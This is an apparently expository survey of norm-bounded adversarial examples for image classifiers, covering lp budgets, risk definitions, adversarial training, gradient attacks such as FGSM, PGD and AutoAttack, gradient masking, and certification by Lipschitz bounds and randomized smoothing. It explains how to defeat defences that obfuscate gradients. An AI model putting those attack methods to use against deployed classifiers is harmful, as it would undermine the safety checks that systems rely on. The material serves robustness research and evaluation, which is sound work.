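# Norm-bounded adversarial perturbations: why small input changes flip a classifier, what explanations miss, and what robustness costs

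## What a norm-bounded adversarial example is

A norm-bounded adversarial example is an input that a classifier mislabels after someone changes it by no more than a small fixed amount. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most of the research concerns photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a slightly altered copy of each. The copies look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled every copy in the demonstration "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

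Random changes of that size have almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The noise was so strong (a standard deviation of 1) that a person can hardly read the digits, but accuracy on these images was still 51%. Perturbations they computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

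Adversarial examples are still an unsolved problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested an ordinary modern network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but none reliably once an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8/255.

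People were fooling classifiers on purpose years before 2013. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the practice to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by editing the emails. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) extended such attacks to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. The attacker starts from a malicious file and alters it by following the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest, until the classifier labels it legitimate. The altered file must stay within a maximum distance of the original. The paper demonstrates the attack on handwritten digits and on malware in PDF files.

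Both 2013 papers bound the size of the change, but for different reasons. Biggio and colleagues use the distance to represent the attacker's effort or the need to keep a spam message readable. Szegedy and colleagues wanted a change too small to alter what the picture shows, and most later work on images has kept that aim.

### Measuring the size of a change

A classifier, written f, takes an input x made of d numbers and returns a score for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. For a colour image, the numbers are the red, green and blue values of every pixel, usually rescaled between 0 and 1. A loss L measures how bad a prediction is, given the correct label y. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Training needs a smoother loss, most often cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label.

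A perturbation, written δ, is a list of d numbers added to the input. Its size is its lp norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The lp norm with p = 1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the largest change dominates, and the l-infinity norm is the size of that change. The l0 "norm" is the number of values changed. It is not strictly a norm, but the literature groups it with the others.

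These measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, so 3,072 values:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| 100 values by 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| One value by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faint change to the whole image is the smallest of the three in l-infinity and the largest in every other column.

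The norm ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x in the chosen norm, where ε is the budget. The ball is round in l2 and a cube in l-infinity, where each value may change by up to ε independently of the others. An attacker modifying an image must also keep every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is still an image.

### The usual budgets

Most published results use one of a few budgets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that 0.3 in l-infinity is a common choice for MNIST. This is about ten times the l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10, but it is tolerable because each MNIST pixel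 is essentially either ink or blank.

The l2 length of 1.74 in the table is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, which is about 55.4. That length is the distance from the center of the l-infinity ball to its corners, and it is more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, the l2 budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value. But an attacker can also use all of it to change one value by half its range, which exceeds the l-infinity budget. Neither ball contains the other, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the norm is also given.

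The l2 length of a perturbation also depends on the number of values in the image. At a common ImageNet input size, 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives an l2 length of about 6.1, even though each value changes by half as much as on CIFAR-10. All of these lengths are small compared with the size of the image space. For example, two CIFAR-sized images of pure random noise are about 22.6 apart in l2, based on the expected squared distance of 512 that Salvatore and colleagues give.

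In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a budget much smaller than 8/255. An 8-bit image file discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every value changes by less than that. Their demonstration on an ImageNet photograph used a budget of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of the file after the network's rescaling. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is eight times the 1/255 step, so the argument from precision does not cover it. It rests instead on researchers' judgement, since Croce and colleagues took thresholds from the literature that had been chosen so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball.

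Real attackers don't have to stay inside these balls. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the lp setting highly limited but defend its use. A classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail outside it too, although one that resists small lp perturbations may still fail against more realistic attacks. The setting is also precise enough for someone to prove a claimed defence wrong.

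### Adversarial examples, risk and accuracy

Take an input x with correct label y, and suppose that the classifier labels x correctly. An adversarial example for x is a point x + δ such that

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \ne y.$$

Carlini and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether the classifier must label the original input correctly. Requiring this keeps ordinary mistakes from being counted as adversarial examples.

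An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance and succeeds only if the classifier predicts t. This is harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, uses the terms error-generic and error-specific instead. The ostrich pictures came from a targeted attack. In malware detection, often the only error of interest is a malicious program classified as harmless.

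Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that produced the target label, rather than fixing a budget. For untargeted attacks, it is easy to convert between the two formulations. If we knew the distance from each correctly classified image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, robust accuracy at budget ε would be the share of test images that are classified correctly and whose distance exceeds ε.

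The standard risk of a classifier is its expected loss on inputs drawn from the data. Its robust risk, also called adversarial risk, is the expected loss when an attacker first moves each input to the worst point of its ball:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,L(f(x),y), \qquad R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta),y).$$

Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker sees each image before choosing a perturbation for it. With the 0-1 loss, clean accuracy is one minus the standard risk and robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk, both measured on a test set. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) describes the robust risk geometrically. For each class, it expands the region where the classifier answers wrongly by ε in every direction. The robust risk is the probability that an input of that class falls in the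 expanded region, averaged over the classes. A region too thin to matter for clean accuracy can cover nearly all inputs after this expansion.

Standard and robust risk are equal when the budget is zero, and robust risk is never lower than standard risk, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the difference boundary risk. The CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues measured has a standard risk of 5.22% and a robust risk of 100%, so its boundary risk is 94.78%. This means that every image it classifies correctly has a neighbour within the budget that it misclassifies.

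Exact robust accuracy is rarely available. Croce and colleagues note that computing it for lp balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method scales to large cases. Attacks search the ball for an adversarial example and give an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find more. Certificates prove that a ball contains no adversarial examples, which gives a lower bound. The 0% above is exact because accuracy cannot be lower.

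A worst-case measure also treats a ball containing one bad point the same as a ball full of them. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, object to this using the example of a medical classifier facing noisy scanners. A network that is completely robust on 80% of patients but is often fooled by random noise on the rest might be worse in a hospital than one that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall. They propose averaging over random perturbations as a complement to the worst case. That seems right when nobody is attacking, but when somebody may be, averages can hide the failure that matters. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

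### Three definitions that come apart

The definition above compares the prediction at the altered input with the true label of the original. Other papers compare that prediction with something else, often without saying so. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature into three definitions. Here, x′ is the altered input, f(x) is the predicted label, and c(x) is the true label.

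- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's output has changed.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The output differs from the true label of the altered input.

All three agree if the classifier classifies the original input correctly and the true label stays constant across the ball, but they can disagree if either condition fails.

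Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, use parity to show how badly. Let the input be a string of three bits and the true label "even" or "odd", according to the number of ones. The attacker may flip one bit. Compare a perfect classifier with a useless one that always answers "even":

| Classifier and flip | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
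|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, 101 to 100 | adversarial | adversarial | not adversarial |
| Always "even", 101 to 100 | not adversarial | not adversarial | adversarial |
| Always "even", 100 to 101 | not adversarial | adversarial | not adversarial |

The perfect classifier correctly changes its answer from "even" to "odd", because the string itself has changed. Since one flip always changes the true label, the perfect classifier's robust risk is 1 under the corrupted-instance definition and 0 under the error-region definition. The bottom row is an ordinary mistake about the original string, and requiring the classifier to be right before the change would exclude it. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) points out that, under the prediction-change definition, the new prediction may be the right one if the classifier was wrong to begin with.

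The definitions also disagree on functions other than parity. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when four particular bits are all 1, and a learner's rule requires those four bits and 36 others to be 1. On random strings the rule almost always outputs 0, and an attacker has to flip about 20 bits on average to make it output 1, so it looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. But flipping only the zeros among the four relevant bits, two on average, makes the true label 1 while the rule still outputs 0. Diochnos and colleagues prove general bounds that show the same gap. They argue for the error-region definition as the default, and Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer it.

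Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) raise a related objection in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. Suppose two inputs lie closer together than the budget and have different true labels. Any classifier that gets both right must change its answer between them, so the corrupted-instance definition marks it as vulnerable at both. They propose using a reference classifier, which for images is human vision. A perturbation then counts as adversarial only if the reference gives the original and the altered input the same label, and the classifier agrees with the reference on the original but not on the altered input. They reproduce pictures in which an l2 budget of 6, twelve times the benchmark's figure for CIFAR-10, is enough to change what the image shows.

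Most experiments use the corrupted-instance definition because the dataset contains the original input's label but usually not the altered copy's. Wang and colleagues say this is why the error region is typically impossible to measure, and a reference classifier has the same problem. Using the original's label for the copy should be harmless when the budget is small enough, but it becomes less reliable as the ball grows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers the extreme case for strings of bits, where the ball covers the whole space. The best classifier under the corrupted-instance definition then gives every input the same label, while the best under the error-region definition is the true labelling. So a theorem that robustness conflicts with accuracy may depend on which definition it uses.

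### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for network weights, written θ, that make the average loss on the data small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the standard risk in that recipe with the robust risk:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

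The trainer chooses weights that keep the loss small (the outer minimum) even after an attacker who knows those weights has moved each input to the point in its ball where the loss is highest (the inner maximum). Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimization, which Mądry and colleagues trace to the statistician Abraham Wald.

At each step of adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images instead of the originals. If the attack always found the perturbation with the highest loss, and that loss were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on those inputs. In practice the attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the measured loss is a lower bound on the true maximum. A network can therefore do well against the attack it trained on and still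 have adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find.

### Explanations and accounts

The word "explanation" has two uses in this literature. Szegedy and colleagues mention methods for explaining a classifier's decisions by identifying the parts of an image that led to a correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues use "explaining" in their title to mean giving a theory of why adversarial examples exist. It is clearer to use "explanation" only for a statement about a single prediction, such as a map of the pixels that mattered to it, and "account" for a theory of the phenomenon.

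An explanation of a single prediction concerns one input x, whereas robust accuracy also depends on every other point in the ball around x. An account of why adversarial examples exist has to cover many inputs and many networks. It also has to explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another trained on different data, as Szegedy and colleagues found. Salvatore and colleagues list four competing accounts: the nearly linear behaviour of networks, their reliance on patterns that predict the label but break under small changes, badly placed decision boundaries, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They then add a geometric account of their own.

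## What attacks and certificates show about a trained network

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation in a norm ball has an exact formula. Suppose there are two classes and the score of an input x is w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of every change multiplied by its weight. If each input value may change by at most ε, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

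$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The other lp norms follow the same rule, which comes from Hölder's inequality:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The q norm is the dual of the p norm. The l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other, and l2 is its own dual. An attacker with an l2 budget therefore moves the input along w, while one with an l1 budget puts the whole change on the value with the largest weight, as far as the pixel range allows.

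An input the size of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight in w is either 0.01 or −0.01, the l1 norm of w is 30.72, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 can shift the score by up to 0.96. If every value instead moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.017, about 55 times smaller. The l2 norm of w is 0.55, so an l2 budget of 0.5 can shift the score by up to 0.28.

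Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the unaltered digits to 99% under the worst l-infinity perturbation with a budget of 0.25.

The formula also works as a certificate. If the score is s, no perturbation with an lp norm below |s|/‖w‖q can change its sign, and some perturbation just above that size can. The attack and the certificate therefore give the same number, which is the classifier's exact robustness at x. Nobody has such a formula for a deep network, and the upper bound from attacks is usually well above the lower bound from certificates.

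### One-step and iterative attacks

A network's loss is not linear in its input, but near x it is approximately so: L(x + δ) is close to L(x) plus δ·∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient takes the place of w. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the l-infinity rule to it:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

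"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient computation. In the paper's best-known example, the method altered a photograph so that GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". On MNIST, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 gave a maxout network an error rate of 89.4%. The paper argues that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and cites the success of such a crude method as support.

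They also used the method for an early form of adversarial training, which reduced the error rate on such perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, as the cancellation in the linear example would suggest. But the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, and a better search could only raise it.

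Projected gradient descent is the standard better search. It repeats the gradient step many times, recomputing the gradient as it goes:

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the norm ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed input.
3. Take a small step that increases the loss. In l-infinity, this means moving every value by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
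4. If the result is outside the ball or the valid pixel range, replace it with the nearest point that satisfies both limits. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and stop when the classifier gives a wrong label or the steps run out.

For l-infinity, with Π standing for the projection, one round is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_t),y)\big).$$

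The l-infinity projection limits the change in each value separately. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a value that has already changed by 7/255 would end up changed by 9/255, and the projection reduces that to 8/255. The l2 projection scales the whole perturbation down to the permitted length. The l1 projection shrinks every change by the same amount, chosen so that the total just meets the budget, and sets changes smaller than that amount to zero.

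Applying the projection at every step matters. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a second limit to ℓ1 attacks, a cap on how much any single value may change. When they enforced the cap during the search, success rates were up to 88 percentage points higher than when they clipped finished perturbations to fit. With caps of at most 32/255, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate against ordinary networks. So ℓ1 attacks typically make large changes to a few values mostly because of how they search, not because success requires it.

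Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent to approximate the inner maximum in adversarial training. They cite Danskin's theorem to justify updating the weights using gradients computed on the perturbed images. If the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found the true maximum, the gradient at that point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The attack may miss that maximum, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee its result.

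### Smallest perturbations and combined attacks

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, with no fixed budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built one by modifying projected gradient descent. The attack first uses the dual-norm rule to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, as if the network were linear. It then shrinks the search ball whenever it finds an adversarial example and expands it whenever it doesn't. Each distance it returns is only an upper bound on the true minimum, since the search may have missed a smaller perturbation.

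These distances give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget from a single run. The share of images still classified correctly, plotted against the budget, starts at clean accuracy and falls towards zero.

Different attacks fail on different images, so evaluators run several and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. The most common combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss based on differences between the scores, which still gives a usable gradient when the network is extremely confident. The third is a minimum-norm attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random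 and uses no gradients. The settings are the same for every model, so a defender can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

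### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those 900. The classifier's robust accuracy is then at most 50%. The 400 successes are conclusive, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered images and see the wrong labels. Some of the other 500 images may also have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

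Shirian and colleagues show that an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. One l1 attack fooled an image classifier on 63.5% of the ImageNet photographs it had labelled correctly. When they also capped each change at 4/255, which made the space easier to search, the success rate rose to 67.25%. The uncapped attack could have used every perturbation available to the capped one, so it must have missed adversarial examples on at least 3.75% of those photographs.

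AutoAttack also misses some adversarial examples. Talluri cites a later attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defences and was designed for networks in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard, lists a "best known accuracy" next to AutoAttack's figure for each defence. The true robust accuracy could be lower than either figure.

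### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients can also fail when adversarial examples exist but the slope of the loss does not lead to them. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences had no certificates but were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets that the original papers had set.

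They found three ways in which a defence could spoil the gradient, and used a different method against each.

The first is an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but substituted a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but accurate enough to guide an attack over many steps.

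The second is randomness. Some defences resize or pad the image at random, or switch off random parts of the network, so the gradient from one random draw is of little use for the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Ten draws per step were enough against one defence.

The third is a very long computation, such as a loop that cleans up the image before classifying it. Gradients passed back through so many steps tend to shrink toward zero or become enormous. The attacker can avoid this by searching over different variables, chosen to produce images that the loop leaves unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

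| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the original paper's attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

All four rows use an l-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255. In the second row, adding the encoding made the network less robust, since adversarial training without it kept about 47% accuracy in the same study. The network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding and had learned to resist only that attack. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training itself.

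The study also lists five warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the network beats one with access, random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none, success does not increase with the perturbation budget, and an unlimited budget does not bring success to 100%. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Perturbations made for another network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger direct attack left it at 80%.

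Passing all five checks does not rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases among defences that inject noise into the network. Talluri describes two findings from 2025 that show the same problem in newer defences. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. Diffusion purification, which tries to remove a perturbation with an image generator, loses its apparent robustness once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the randomness.

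### Curves over all budgets

Scionis and colleagues tried to measure how much a standard evaluation misses. They ran minimum-norm attacks on 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. For every image, they recorded the smallest perturbation any attack found. They then built combinations of attacks that needed less computation, by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improved the result most per unit used. They chose these combinations using 17 of the models and checked them on the other 13.

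At the usual l2 budgets, their largest combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 models. It reduced one ImageNet model's measured robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. In l-infinity, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 13 of 30 models, and it was weaker by an average of 0.2 points on the models held back for checking. AutoAttack's figures therefore look fairly tight for l-infinity, the norm researchers have studied most, and looser for l2.

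The curves also show that a model's ranking depends on the budget. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied. The ranking depends just as much on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under l-infinity, summed over the whole curve, ranked in the bottom half under l0, l1 and l2.

More computation can only lower a model's curve, so Scionis and colleagues stop testing a new model early if its curve after a quick test is already below an established model's curve after the full test. The new model would rank lower in their benchmark, but it may still be more robust, because the established model's curve is only an upper bound. Their attacks can't fairly evaluate a defence that masks gradients, as they acknowledge, because the attacks all rely on gradients.

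### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A certificate has to cover every point of the ball, including those that no search would visit. One way to do this is to limit how fast the network's output can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. Let F be the list of class scores and k the predicted class. If F has Lipschitz constant K, measured in the lp norm for both input and output, then the prediction cannot change within the radius

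$$r(x)=\frac{F_k(x)-\max_{j\neq k}F_j(x)}{2^{1/q}\,K}.$$

This is the central theorem of *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). It follows from the dual-norm rule. The numerator is the margin, the predicted class's lead over its closest rival. The lead over any one rival is a linear function of the scores, with weight 1 on the predicted class and −1 on the rival. The lq norm of those two weights is 2^(1/q), which is the square root of 2 in l2. When the input moves by ‖δ‖, the scores move by at most K‖δ‖, so the lead shrinks by at most 2^(1/q)K‖δ‖ and cannot reach zero inside the radius.

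A large margin does not by itself show that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

Computing K exactly is NP-hard (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*), so people usually multiply the constants of the separate layers instead. This gives a valid upper bound, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true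 constant is 1. The certified radius would be a quarter of the radius that the true constant gives, and in a deep network such errors multiply.

Researchers therefore build networks whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of 1. They often make every weight matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. Training must also increase the margins, because a network with a small constant and tiny margins gets certified radii close to zero. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, use attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

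### Exact and relaxed verification

A verifier takes a trained network, an input and a perturbation budget, and tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within that budget. In principle, an exact verifier always reaches an answer. Most networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is linear and the case is easy to solve. But if 50 units could each be on or off depending on the perturbation, there are up to 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. Good solvers can rule out many of them together, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods had not yet scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units.

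Relaxed verifiers give up completeness for speed. For each layer of the network, they compute a simple region guaranteed to contain every value the units could take. If the output layer's region contains no wrong answer, the prediction is certified. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the wrong answer may lie in a part of the region that no allowed input reaches.

A tiny network shows where the excess comes from. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit can only bound the output between −2 and 2, because it doesn't record that the units are always equal. Tighter relaxations keep some of these relationships between units but require more computation.

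### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does not need to look inside the network. It takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. The noise has standard deviation σ in every input value. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the top label under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's prediction cannot change within the l2 radius

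$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If nothing is known about p_B except that it is at most 1 − p_A, this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the top label has a probability of 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. If we also know that the runner-up has a probability of at most 0.005, the full formula gives a radius of 1.23.

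The proof considers the worst classifier that would be consistent with what we know. An attacker shifts the input by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all the classifiers that give the top label with probability p_A on the original cloud, which one gives it least often on the shifted cloud? Cohen and colleagues show that it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For this classifier, the probability of the top label after the shift is

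$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the probability from 0.99 to 0.91 at worst, and one of length 1.16 can reduce it to one half. A longer perturbation could make another label win. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f, because the linear classifier in the proof fails just outside this one.

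The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an l2 length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise masks the perturbation. The classifier f must still recognize the noisy picture, which gets harder as the noise increases.

Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz approach. Brau and colleagues note that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probabilities gives functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, for any f. Averaging over noise therefore provides the known constant that other methods have to build into the network.

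Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower bound. This bound limits the radius even when all the noisy copies get the same label. With 1,000 copies and a 0.1% risk of error, the bound is 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the bound rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.91. A certificate is therefore very probably true, but not certain, and may take thousands of runs of the network.

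The guarantee is for l2, but it also covers a smaller l-infinity ball. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes some of the strongest l-infinity certificates to this kind of conversion. The l-infinity radius is much smaller because the corners of the l-infinity ball must fit inside the l2 ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, the radius shrinks by a factor of 55.4, so an l2 radius of 1.16 guarantees only about 5.3/255 in l-infinity, less than the usual budget of 8/255.

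### Certified and attacked accuracy compared

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate at the chosen budget.

The best recent certified accuracies without sampling error come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and up to two billion weights, and its optimizer keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. The best CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an l2 budget of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42.

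| Images and l2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, best model tested |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | 55.8% (Hu and colleagues) | – |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | – | 77.1% (Scionis and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 22.4% (Hu and colleagues); 37% with smoothing, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | – |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% with smoothing, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | 31.3% (Scionis and colleagues) |

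The CIFAR-10 budgets differ slightly, but certified accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.5, the certified network's accuracy is therefore at most 55.8%, at least 21 points below the best model's accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, at a budget of 3.0, the gap is 19 points, even though the attacked models were trained against l-infinity rather than l2 perturbations.

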